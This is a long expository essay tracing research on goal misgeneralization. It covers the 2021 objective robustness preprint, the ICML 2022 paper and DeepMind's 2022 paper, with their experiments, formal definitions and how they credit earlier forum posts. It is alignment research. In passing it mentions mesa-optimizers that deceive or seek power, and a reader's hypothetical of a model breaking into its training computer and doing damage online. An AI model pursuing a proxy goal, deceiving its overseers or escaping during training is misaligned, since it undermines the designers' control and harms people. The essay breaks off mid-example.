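The preprint defines objective robustness failure for an agent trained to maximize a reward $R(s, a, s')$, which depends on the current state, the action and the next state. The failure occurs if the agent is deployed in a changed environment and earns little reward *because* it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other function $R' \neq R$, called its behavioral objective.

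An observer could invent an $R'$ for any behavior, even random twitching. Koch and colleagues therefore adopt the intentional stance, which Shah had recommended in 2019, and attribute an objective to a system only if doing so helps predict its behavior. They do not assume that the agent represents the objective internally. Their definition thus matches Barnett and Shah's position in the earlier argument about search, although the preprint does not mention that argument.

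They list three conditions that plausibly have to hold for the failure to occur. First, training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over, since otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of moves that fail when anything changes. Second, some proxy must roughly track the reward during training. Third, the proxy must stop tracking the reward after training. The first two are easy to meet, because most real problems need varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Even when all three hold, the agent might still learn the true reward. Whether it does depends on its inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions over others.

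Following RFLO, the preprint suggests that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler or easier to predict than the true reward. A proxy also has an advantage if it gives frequent feedback while the true reward is rare. Where the true reward is hard to predict, a larger network might fail *less* often, because it has the capacity to model the reward properly. None of the four experiments varies network size, so this remained a conjecture.

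Hubinger had anticipated an obvious objection to all such experiments in 2019. If the coin and the end of the level always coincide in training, it seems unreasonable to expect the agent to know which one mattered. Koch and colleagues accept the premise and reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. They compare it to the difficulty an observer has in inferring a reward from behavior in inverse reinforcement learning. Here the agent is in the observer's position, and its history of actions and rewards fits many reward functions that give different rewards in new situations.

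### Four experiments

All four experiments use modified games from Procgen, a benchmark of simple arcade games with automatically generated levels. Koch and colleagues trained each agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, unless they state otherwise. One run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

The network was a standard one for such games, with no memory or access to earlier frames, so it chose each action from the current image alone. The agents showed the failure although nothing had been added to encourage the internal search that Hubinger had thought necessary in 2019, but nobody tested whether they performed such a search.

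In the CoinRun test, the coin was in a random but reachable place in levels the agent had not seen. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but otherwise went past it to the far right end of the level. Shah especially liked this example because it is particularly clear that the agent's skills generalized but its objective did not.

In the first maze experiment, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese sat in the upper right corner of every training maze and in a random place in the test mazes, where the agent ignored it and went to the usual corner. (The preprint's main text twice puts the agent in the *lower* right corner. Its figure caption and the forum post both have the upper right.)

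Koch and colleagues suspected that the agents learned to "go right" in both games because it is a simple rule about actions. This only partly matches Hubinger's 2019 prediction that agents would favor proxies that are easy to optimize and simple to specify in terms of what they observe. The yellow coin is a very simple visual target, but the agent went past it. Adam Shimi pointed out in a comment on the forum post that the explanation fits the maze less well, because getting to the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze is not as simple as always moving right.

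In the second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow gem placed at random, so position was not a cue. The test mazes contained a yellow star and a red gem. The agent went to the yellow star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner, which showed that it had generalized by color rather than shape.

This experiment is the weakest of the four as an example of failure. The coin agent did badly on a reward that still had a clear meaning in the test levels, whereas "reach the yellow gem" has no clear meaning in a maze without one. Koch and colleagues recognize this in a caption, which describes the result as undesirable *if* the designers wanted an agent that collects gems. The same behavior would be fine if they wanted an agent that seeks yellow objects. The experiment is better evidence about inductive bias, since something in the network or the training algorithm determines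 what the agent pursues when the training reward does not.

The fourth experiment builds Barnett's Keys and Chests out of the Procgen game *Heist*. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in the top right corner of the screen, where the game displays the ones the agent is already carrying.

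The detour reduces the agent's discounted return even if the agent eventually opens every chest. Training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so opening a chest 100 steps late yields only $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$ of its value. The agent in the other three games could follow a perfect proxy in training, but here the proxy is imperfect. The agent overvalues collecting keys, which is a necessary step toward the reward.

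Koch and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi wondered whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" might fit just as well. Barnett's hand-written comparison agents might have settled this, but the preprint reports no such comparison. For the mazes and for Keys and Chests, it describes what the agents did and supplies videos, but gives no success rates. The videos are good evidence that the failure occurs, but it is much less clear how often it occurs in those three settings.

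### How many moved coins it takes

The preprint does give frequencies for CoinRun. To see how stable the failure was, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the training levels (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%, according to the figure's caption). They then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. In an objective failure, it reached the end without getting the coin. An agent that hit the coin by accident on its way to the end counted as neither.

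Objective failures became rarer as the coin was moved in a larger share of training levels. Shimi noted from the figure that placing the coin randomly in even 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third. This suggests that the coin agent's mistake is easy to correct when the designers know which two things to separate. The same fix does not help with a proxy that nobody has thought of, which is the situation Hubinger worried about in very advanced systems.

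Shimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent, which the preprint does not discuss. He guessed that a few moved coins might teach the agent to try something more complicated than going right, but not to do it well. If so, some of the drop in objective failures may come from agents no longer reaching the end of the level at all. The overall pattern still favors the preprint's interpretation that varied training helps the agent find the true objective.

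The preprint connects this to existing robustness research. Several groups had worked on training methods meant to find features whose relation to the right answer stays the same across environments. One came from David Krueger, who later co-authored the ICML paper. Koch and colleagues thought such methods might reduce objective failures but did not try any.

### Looking inside the coin agent

The forum post describes experiments meant to find out what the CoinRun agent had learned internally. They use the tools of *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier article in which Jacob Hilton and others analyzed an agent trained on the ordinary game. That article seemed to show the agent assigning value to the coin. The 2021 team first tested the published agent and found that, like their own, it ignored a coin that had been moved.

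The network has two outputs: an actor, which chooses the next action, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the current state. The agent does not use the critic's estimate directly to pick its actions, so the two could conflict. Perhaps the critic still assigned value to the coin while the actor steered the agent past it.

jbkjr and Langosco looked for this in three ways. They highlighted the parts of the screen that raised the critic's estimate, and found that a coin in an unusual place generally no longer did. They then repeated the article's search for features, meaning patterns of internal activity that respond to particular objects. On ordinary levels one feature had seemed to detect coins. On levels with moved coins, several features responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or colored ground, and none detected coins regardless of context. They called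 these results somewhat inconclusive. Finally, they followed the critic's estimate through one whole test episode. It may have reacted to the coin, but it reacted far more strongly when the agent saw that it was about to reach the right-hand wall.

Hilton agreed in a comment that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but found several problems with the first two tests. The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the team's test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks some gray squares in the top left of the screen. The test levels therefore differed from the training levels more than the team may have realized, and the missing squares, rather than the coin, could have caused some of the change inside the network.

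The team had also used the altered levels twice, first to select the most important directions of internal activity and then to measure how much value each carried. A coin direction might still carry some value but be too weak for the procedure to select. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and measuring them on altered ones. Even then, the coin's value could drop because the early layers responded less to a coin in an unusual place, or because the later layers gave that response less weight. Hilton expected both.

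His last point was that the pictures illustrating each feature show the most extreme examples in the data, so coins can appear in most of them even when the feature puts only a small weight on coins. In the original article, every picture for one feature contained a buzzsaw, yet the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

These objections considerably weaken the feature analysis but don't affect the behavioral result. They leave the single episode as the main evidence that the critic also favors the end of the level, and Shimi asked whether the team had tried more than one. Shah wrote in summarizing the work that both actor and critic pay much more attention to the wall than to the coin, which is a somewhat stronger claim than this evidence supports.

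### Whom the 2021 version credits

Koch and colleagues call RFLO the main inspiration for their paper and base their account of which proxies a model will learn on RFLO's. They write that misaligned learned optimizers are a special case of objective robustness failure and that their paper is about the general case.

They credit the term "objective robustness" to Hubinger, who introduced it in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. They cite Mikulik's 2019 post for the distinction between failing incapably and capably pursuing the wrong objective. They also cite a 2018 paper on reward modeling by Jan Leike and colleagues, which used the phrase "reward-result gap" for a mismatch between a model's training objective and the objective its behavior suggests. Apart from RFLO, that paper is the only source they cite for the general idea that is not a forum post.

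Koch and colleagues write that the first maze implements "an idea from Hubinger" and that Barnett "first suggested" Keys and Chests. They name no source for the CoinRun test or the maze with the gem. Both follow the general approach in Hubinger's 2019 proposals, but no earlier forum proposal seems to have used either design.

Four of the preprint's 36 references are Alignment Forum posts: two by Hubinger, one by Barnett and one by Mikulik. The list wrongly dates Hubinger's maze post to 2020, which makes Barnett's post look earlier than the one it answered. Hubinger published his on 23 September 2019, and Barnett responded within days.

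The list omits Barnett's two posts on failures without internal search, even though the preprint's position is much the same. It also omits Shah's 2019 draft proposal and the 2016 texts by Yudkowsky and Christiano that the ICML paper later named. Shah and Hubinger appear in the acknowledgments, and Barnett appears only in the citations.

Koch and colleagues claim credit for demonstrating the failure, not for the idea. In the abstract they describe their results as "the first explicit empirical demonstrations" of it, and in the introduction they repeat the claim with the words "to our knowledge". In the discussion, they allow that people who work with deep reinforcement learning may generally know that such failures are possible, but say there had been little discussion of them as a separate kind. They also concede that their experiments show the failure exists but do not prove that it will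 occur in problems anyone cares about. They add that the distinction itself is recent and that a better one might replace it.

### Two ways to divide the problem

The second forum post of 23 June, also by Koch and Langosco, is about how to describe the experiments' results. It contrasts two approaches that alignment researchers were using, often without saying which one.

RFLO and *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* take the objective-focused approach, in which designers first specify the right objective and then make sure that the model adopts it. Koch and Langosco thought this approach useful if future models plan flexibly toward goals that researchers can find inside them. Otherwise it relies on the behavioral objective, a concept they found hard to define.

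Hubinger had defined the behavioral objective as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from unlimited observation of the agent. If the method assumes that everything the agent does is optimal, it will infer that an agent that keeps falling into pits has the objective of being in pits. Every agent then performs perfectly on its own behavioral objective, so no failure counts as a capability failure. If capability is instead measured by the training reward, an agent that can't do anything useful also counts as having the wrong objective. The method could allow for mistakes, but someone would have to decide which behavior is a mistake and which reflects a strange preference. And if the observer has seen only limited behavior, many objectives fit it and predict different future behavior.

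A reader raised a similar objection under Mikulik's post. Koch and Langosco add that someone who knew what a model would do in every situation would already know whether it was safe, and would not need to talk about its objective.

The generalization-focused approach, which they attribute to Shah, divides alignment into two problems. The first is to find a training objective that produces the behavior people want on the training distribution, and the second is to make sure that the model behaves acceptably everywhere else. This makes "outer alignment" a much weaker requirement than in Hubinger's scheme, where the objective has to be right even in the limit of perfect training and infinite data. The argument for weakening it is that training never applies the objective outside the training data, so the scores it would have given there cannot affect the model. On this view, the coin reward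 was adequate because it produced an agent that got the coin in every kind of level it trained on, and the later failure was one of generalization.

Under this approach, capability failures and objective failures lie at two ends of a spectrum. One could describe the coin agent as lacking the general skill of pursuing coins. Koch and Langosco find it more natural to say it has a robust skill (getting past obstacles) but the wrong objective, though they do not think behavior alone supports a sharp technical distinction between the two descriptions. The approach also covers models that follow a mix of rules of thumb and have no clear goal, and deceptive models whose goals show only after training.

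A reader of the post raised a case that is hard to classify under the scheme. Suppose that halfway through training, a model breaks into the computer that is training it and starts doing damage over the internet. Because the disaster happens during training, it is not obvious whether the fault lies in the training objective or in generalization.

Shah strongly preferred the second approach. In the Alignment Newsletter, where the experiments were the lead item, he added that his preference was not independent evidence for the approach, because the post's description of it came from some of his own presentations and comments and from his conversations with the post's authors. He therefore contributed more to the 2021 work than the preprint's reference list suggests, though the acknowledgments and the second post both show his involvement. He worked at DeepMind by then, and noted that the newsletter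 gave his personal views.

### Why the authors avoided "inner alignment"

Koch and Langosco used "objective robustness" for their results under either approach. They preferred it to "inner alignment", which many readers associated with mesa-optimizers, because they did not want to give the false impression that they had demonstrated mesa-optimization for the first time. They were not fully satisfied with their own term either, and asked the community to settle on a vocabulary, partly so that machine learning researchers outside the community could follow the discussion.

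Readers did not agree on the terms. One proposed the reverse, with "inner alignment failure" covering every case of this kind and "mesa-optimization failure" covering the narrow one. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a later forum post, called Hubinger's definitions clever but hard to explain to beginners, who expect inner and outer alignment to be a pair. It proposed defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective, so that inner and outer alignment together would produce intent alignment. That scheme no longer includes objective robustness, which the post suggested fits more naturally in the generalization-focused scheme.

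A commenter there explained the risk of measuring an agent's competence against an objective inferred from limited behavior. If the experiments so far are consistent with objectives X, Y and Z, and the agent then does badly at X in a new environment, it may have lost its skill or may never have been pursuing X. The commenter suggested reserving "mesa-objective" for whatever objective fits the agent's behavior in every possible environment. Koch doubted that anyone could separate an agent from its surroundings cleanly enough to test this, and preferred to define the objective over a limited set of environments.

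Outside these threads, the older term stayed in use. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, titled his YouTube video on the team's results "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment".

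## The ICML 2022 paper and how it credits forum writing

In July 2022, about fourteen months after the preprint, Langosco and colleagues published the conference version in ICML's proceedings. It keeps the preprint's four games and calls the failure "goal misgeneralization". David Krueger, who joined the team after the preprint, proposed the main theoretical addition, a formal definition. The paper also adds new measurements and rewrites the account of earlier work, crediting some forum writing more fully than the preprint did and some less fully.

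The change of name from "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization" left a few traces in the text. Langosco and colleagues write that learning stable features might "increase goal misgeneralization", when they clearly mean the opposite. The sentence would make sense with the old term.

### Agents and devices

Both versions describe the failure informally in almost the same words. The preprint relied on the intentional stance to decide whether an agent has an objective, which leaves a lot to the observer's judgment. In the ICML version, Langosco and colleagues add a calculation from *Agents and Devices*, a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau and two colleagues.

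The calculation compares two explanations of a policy's behavior. Under one, the policy is an agent, which acts to achieve some objective. Under the other, it is a device, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action and has no objective. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning the record of one episode. The agent mixture and the device mixture each give it a probability:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\, p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d).$$

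The first sum runs over every objective $R$ that the policy might have. The prior $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the probability an observer gives to that objective before seeing any behavior, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent with that objective would produce the trajectory. The sum is therefore the probability of the trajectory if the policy has some objective unknown to the observer. The second sum does the same for every fixed rule $d$. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues explain the two sums as the probability of the trajectory if the policy is goal-directed and if it is not.

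The probability for a device is easy to define because one can run its rule in the environment and observe the trajectories. For an agent, the observer must make an assumption about how well agents pursue their objectives. A popular choice is the maximum entropy model, which makes $p(\tau \mid R)$ proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so a trajectory with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as probable. Another is to train an agent on $R$ and use its distribution of trajectories, although Langosco and colleagues note that this is usually intractable.

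Under the formal definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average over the trajectories it produces there. This excludes agents that reach the intended goal, which fail the first condition, and agents that wander aimlessly, which fail the second. To infer which objective the policy has, an observer can apply Bayes' rule, $p(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,p(R)$.

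The definition deals with one of the complaints Koch and Langosco made about the behavioral objective in June 2021. Because it includes devices as an alternative to agents, an observer of the agent that keeps falling into pits can conclude that it has no objective. The definition also fits one commenter's reply to Mikulik's post, that nobody can separate skill from goals by behavior without further assumptions. Here the assumptions are the two priors and the model of how agents behave, and anyone who disagrees with the result can see which of them to dispute.

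### The check on a grid

Langosco and colleagues tried out the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. An agent can move up, down, left or right, and one square is the goal. They did not train a network for this test. They generated paths by rule, to imitate policies that had learned to reach a goal in a fixed place:

- In the in-distribution case, the path is the shortest one from a random start to the usual goal square.
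- In the goal misgeneralization case, the goal has moved, but the path still goes straight to the usual square.
- In the capability failure case, the policy has memorized a single route. From a random start it moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross that route, which it then follows to the goal.
- In the robust case, the path is the shortest one to wherever the goal is.

For the agent mixture, each possible objective gives a reward of 1 for being on one particular square and 0 elsewhere. There is one objective for every accessible square and one for whichever square currently holds the goal, all equally probable. The agent takes the best action for its objective, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it acts at random. The calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 to avoid assuming a particular level of skill. A device observes only the type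 of cell in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and has one preferred action for each type, with random actions mixed in the same way. All devices are also equally probable.

The paper gives the results as negative logarithms, so a *smaller* number means that the mixture explains the path better.

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
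| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from the other two if agents and devices are equally probable to begin with:

$$p(\text{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

For the misgeneralizing policy, the difference between the two logarithms is $30 - 14.1 = 15.9$. Since $e^{15.9}$ is about 8 million, the agent mixture makes the path about 8 million times as probable as the device mixture does. The probability that the policy is an agent is about 0.9999999, which the paper gives as 0.9999. For the policy with the memorized route, the difference is $69 - 72 = -3$. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.050, the probability of an agent is $0.050 / 1.050$, or about 0.047. The paper gives 0.0674, which corresponds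 to a difference of about $-2.6$. Rounding accounts for this, because 69.2 and 71.8 would appear in the table as 69 and 72.

The device mixture explains purposeful paths poorly because a device facing an empty cell always prefers the same move. If a route goes up through some empty cells and right through others, the mixture can explain it only by treating some of the moves as mistakes, whereas the whole route fits an agent heading for one square.

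In the capability failure, the fifty moves are picked at random from four directions, so the path has a probability of $4^{-50}$. The negative logarithm of that is 69.3, almost exactly the figure for the device mixture. Neither mixture captures any pattern in the path, and the agent mixture does slightly worse than chance. The definition therefore gives the right answer, but by a difference of 3, compared with 15 or more in the other rows. The test also covers only an incompetent policy that wanders, and one that failed in some orderly way would be harder to classify.

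### Limits of the definition

Langosco and colleagues call their definition "practically limited" because it is hard to choose a sensible prior over objectives and the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system of several agents doesn't naturally fit either category.

Langosco et al. did not calculate the mixtures for any of the game-playing agents. Instead, they propose a behavioral objective that fits what the agent does. They accept that other objectives might fit too, and consider it enough that a plausible proxy exists. The main experiments therefore still depend on the informal definition.

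The coin agent might not pass the formal test. A rule such as "move right, and jump if something is in the way" has no objective, and it might explain the agent's path about as well as any objective does. Every trained network without memory is a rule from observations to actions, so whether the agent passes depends on how much prior probability such a complicated rule gets. Barnett's lunar lander, which steers by a short list of fixed routines, would raise the same difficulty.

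The two conditions also do not require the agent to have the wrong goal. Suppose an agent heads for the moved coin and dies at the last jump. Its reward is low and its path looks purposeful, so it meets the definition, although its goal was the intended one. An observer could rule this case out by working out which objective best explains the path, but the definition does not require that step. It also does not specify how low the reward must be.

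### Changes to the four experiments

Langosco and colleagues report that the behavior in each experiment was consistent across ten repetitions with different random starting conditions (random seeds). The preprint had no such statement covering all the experiments. They also give some of the frequencies missing from the preprint.

They redesigned the second maze. The agent now trains on a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and the test mazes contain a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The margin of error is about six percentage points. In the preprint's version, which used a gem and a star, the agent "always" followed color unless it got stuck in a corner. The experiment's main weakness remains, and they again concede in a caption that this is goal misgeneralization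 only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

Krueger proposed a new variation on the first maze. Instead of always putting the cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues put it at random within a region around that corner, and they trained further agents with regions from size 1 to size 16. The corner is a worse guide to the cheese when the region is larger, so agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

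This is the paper's best answer to the worry Hubinger had expressed in 2019, that such demonstrations might be trivial because both goals earn the same reward in training. In the enlarged region the two goals earn different rewards, and the agent still favors the corner. The proxy probably survives because the cheese is always near the corner, so going there is still useful and takes the agent only slightly out of its way.

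In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels again greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. But the paper counts misgeneralization on test levels with moved coins, and capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. The preprint had counted both on the test levels, and Adam Shimi noticed in its results that capability failures rose as the share of moved coins increased. The new figures can't explain this rise because they no longer show how often agents die or get stuck when the coin has moved.

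The paper includes a useful baseline, the result expected from a policy that cannot see the coin and hits it only by accident. Even the agents that had never trained with a moved coin misgeneralized less often than this baseline. The paper's statement that the agent generally "ignores the coin completely" may therefore be slightly too strong, although the paper does not explain the gap.

The Keys and Chests experiment is unchanged. An appendix plot now shows that the agent's reward in mazes with many keys is much lower than its training reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent makes this mistake because it comes across keys more often than it opens chests, so keys give more frequent feedback.

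### What the critic values and what the actor does

The most informative new experiments concern the CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates future reward. After Jacob Hilton found problems with the team's search for features inside the network, their 2021 case that the critic also favored the end of the level depended mostly on a single episode. The conference paper tests the critic's estimates directly and does not repeat the search.

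Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's estimate for each group. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle. A visible coin made no significant difference at any of these positions. Maps of which pixels most affect the estimate also highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. In the appendix, they interpret these maps a little more cautiously and say the coin might still matter somewhat.

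If the actor does what the critic rates highly, a critic that assigns high value to the end wall could explain the actor's behavior. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic should stop at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and in all of them it kept going right and passed through. In the episode plotted in the paper, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

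The actor had therefore learned the proxy "move right", while the critic had learned "move to the wall". Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The result also rules out the possibility that the actor was heading for a tall wall. They conclude that the two components have different inductive biases, and point out that an actor could go wrong in this way even if the critic had learned the correct values.

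The training setup partly explains this result. In training, the coin was at the wall and touching it ended the episode, so the agent never experienced anything beyond that point. "Move right" and "move to the wall" were therefore as hard to tell apart as the coin and the end of the level. On the training levels, an accurate critic would also give its highest estimates next to the wall, just before the reward arrives. Still, the experiment shows that the two components generalized differently even though they share most of their image processing. Correcting only the critic might leave the agent running past the coin.

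### Related work in 2021 and 2022

The table compares what the two versions say about earlier work.

| Subject | Preprint, May 2021 | ICML paper, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| RFLO | The "main inspiration" for the paper | With Mikulik's post, "perhaps the first" to draw the distinction explicitly |
| Which proxies a model learns | Follows RFLO's account | Cites academic papers on simplicity, shortcuts and frequent rewards |
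| The term "objective robustness" | Hubinger introduced it | Hubinger used it |
| Discussions before 2018 | None cited | Yudkowsky and Christiano, both 2016, as "public non-academic discussions" |
| Mesa-optimization | Misaligned learned optimizers are a special case of the failure | A distinct behavior, which the paper does not address |
| Novelty | First demonstrations, "to our knowledge" | First demonstrations, and no "previous academic work" focused on the failure |

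The changes give RFLO more credit in one respect and less in another. The preprint credited the distinction between the two kinds of failure to Mikulik's post. The conference paper adds RFLO, which is fairer, because RFLO had already described a system whose capabilities generalize while its objective does not. Langosco and colleagues also say that these works argue that goal misgeneralization may be catastrophic, "motivating our focus on this type of failure." This still acknowledges influence, but less strongly than calling RFLO the main inspiration.

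The account of proxies changed more. In the preprint, Koch and colleagues introduced their list of factors with "Following Hubinger et al." The ICML paper has a shorter list with much the same ideas, but no longer connects it to RFLO. It says that models tend to learn proxies that are simpler or give more frequent feedback, and cites Singh and colleagues' 2010 paper on reward design for both frequent feedback and the comparison with evolution. The introduction cites RFLO for the point that it may be impossible to predict what objectives an AI system will learn if its task is full of proxies.

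Forum and blog writing accounts for 8 of the 58 references, a slightly larger share than the preprint's 4 of 36. The four additions are the two texts from 2016, a 2017 post by Jessica Taylor and the LessWrong encyclopedia's page on mesa-optimization. A footnote cites the last two for older names such as "subsystem reasoning" and "inner optimizers". The paper still credits Hubinger for the first maze and Barnett for Keys and Chests. It also still misdates Hubinger's 2019 maze post to 2020.

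A new statement of contributions credits Lee Sharkey with the idea for the CoinRun test, for which the preprint had named no source. The statement also says that Koch and Langosco "independently proposed the idea" of demonstrating goal misgeneralization. This presumably means independently of each other, since the statement is meant to divide credit among the authors. That line does not mention that Hubinger and Shah had both drafted such demonstrations in 2019, but the acknowledgments thank both for guidance and feedback.

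The ICML paper broadens the preprint's claim to novelty by dropping the words "to our knowledge" and the remark that people who work with deep reinforcement learning may already know that such failures happen. It also replaces the preprint's suggestion that a better distinction might come along with an argument that goal misgeneralization is "a natural category". But it narrows the claim by limiting the sentence about earlier research to *academic* work, and its related-work section then names the non-academic discussions that this leaves out.

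RFLO is a difficult case for that sentence because it is a technical report on arXiv with a full reference list, and most readers would call it academic. The sentence is easier to defend if RFLO is about a different topic, as the ICML paper argues in its section on mesa-optimization.

### Mesa-optimization as a separate subject

Langosco and colleagues write that RFLO and the texts of 2016 focused on goal misgeneralization *caused by mesa-optimization*. They argue that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization are "distinct behaviors". A mesa-optimizer may have exactly the objective its designers wanted, in which case it does not misgeneralize. It could still cause trouble by pursuing that objective in undesirable ways, for example if a prediction system made its own forecasts come true. It might also deceive people or seek power in situations like those it trained on, whereas goal misgeneralization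 by definition occurs out of distribution. A system can also misgeneralize without being a mesa-optimizer.

This is consistent with the preprint, although it sounds like a reversal. Some mesa-optimizers are also misgeneralizing systems, and this overlap is the preprint's "special case". However, the argument needs a narrow definition of mesa-optimization. In the January 2023 revision, the team added a footnote saying that goal misgeneralization may be equivalent to misaligned mesa-optimization if the definition is broad enough. Hubinger had taken much the same view in 2020, when he told Barnett that an agent with a switch statement was a kind of optimizer.

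The experiments do not test the last reason, because nobody checked whether the trained agents ran an internal search. Langosco and colleagues state it in one sentence and cite no source, but Barnett had argued for it at length. Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, from December 2019, proposed keeping the concern about capabilities that generalize without the right goal and dropping "all unnecessary references to mesa optimization". The January 2020 follow-up, *malign generalization without internal search*, argued the point with the lunar lander. In one exchange in the comments, *Computing the fastest route to Paris doesn’t involve search?*, Barnett used the lander as a counterexample to the view that inner alignment failures occur only when an internal search is misaligned with the training reward. Another commenter suggested death spirals in ants, in which behavior that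 normally works as a search by the whole colony goes wrong, whether or not any individual ant searches.

Neither of Barnett's posts is in the ICML paper's references. At least two of the team, Koch and Langosco, knew of the first, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, because they linked to it in their June 2021 forum post on terminology. The references also omit Shah's draft proposal and *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, in which Hubinger asked readers to say where they got the idea. Omitting Hubinger's post matters little, since the paper cites the longer post in which Hubinger worked the idea out. The omission of Barnett's January 2020 post matters more, because it is the closest earlier match for a position that the paper uses to define its subject.

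### A fuller history or a looser debt

One could read the new related-work section as a fuller history. It goes back three years further than RFLO, cites twice as many informal sources, includes a precedent from a 2010 journal and corrects who is credited with the central distinction. It even cites an encyclopedia entry about "daemons", whereas academic papers often don't cite blog posts at all.

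One could also read it as playing down the forum's influence on the paper. In 2021 RFLO was described as the project's starting point, but in 2022 it is described as an early source that concentrated on a different phenomenon. The paper no longer credits RFLO for its account of proxies or Hubinger for *introducing* a term, and the word "academic" excludes the forum discussions from the work that the paper has to distinguish itself from.

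The text supports both readings, because they concern different kinds of credit. In the ICML version, Langosco and colleagues say more than they did in the preprint about who discussed the problem first, and less about where their own ideas came from. The clearest loss of credit is the change in RFLO's role, since the preprint's wording shows that they drew on it. The difference between "introduced" and "used" is too slight to count for much, and there are good technical reasons for separating the problem from mesa-optimization, whatever the effect on credit. Neither version explains why the wording changed. The acknowledgment to Hubinger and Shah is nearly the same in both.

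## The DeepMind paper of October 2022 and how it credits forum writing

Shah and colleagues posted their preprint on 4 October 2022, less than three months after the ICML paper, and revised it on 2 November. They contrast goal misgeneralization with specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in what its designers asked for. Their main claim, summarized in the subtitle *Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, is that a system can end up with an undesired goal even if its designers specified the right one. Their examples come from several kinds of deep learning system, including language models, so their definition of goal misgeneralization could not depend on rewards or actions.

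### A definition for any learning system

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if three things are true of the model in the test setting:

- The model is capable of achieving the intended goal there.
- Its behavior does not achieve that goal.
- Its behavior fits some other goal, which also fitted its behavior in training.

In the DeepMind paper, a model is capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well. For a language model, a better prompt might be enough. A goal is anything the model's behavior can be seen as achieving, whether or not the model represents it internally. Barnett's lunar lander, which follows a few fixed routines and lands in a red crater, could therefore count as a case of goal misgeneralization, as could a planning agent that made the same mistake.

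The first condition separates a wrong goal from a missing skill. Suppose the coin is moved to a ledge that the CoinRun agent never learned to reach. The agent will run past it to the right whatever its goal is, and an observer who sees only this might wrongly conclude that the agent's goal isn't the coin. If a little extra training gets the agent onto the ledge, it probably already had most of the skill and the problem was its goal.

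The distinction matters because the two problems may need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with a policy that plans using two internal models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that estimates how much reward those outcomes will bring. Better predictions should make the policy less likely to fail through incompetence. But if the reward estimates are biased, better predictions could make things worse, because the policy would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

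The tuning test is imprecise because "quickly" has no fixed meaning. A commenter under Mikulik's post on the two axes proposed much the same test, which has the same weakness because a short round of training might create a skill instead of redirecting an existing one. The CoinRun experiments with a few moved coins don't show whether the original agent would pass, because Koch and Langosco's team trained the agents in those experiments from scratch instead of tuning one that was already trained.

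The third condition is too easy to satisfy if any goal is allowed. Hubinger and colleagues had noted in 2019 that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, namely to behave like a bottle cap, which it achieves perfectly in every situation. Applying the definition therefore requires judgment about which goals are worth considering, as it did in the 2021 preprint.

### Two ways to choose a flight

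A small worked example about booking flights shows how a wrong goal can fit the training data perfectly. Suppose a system scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night:

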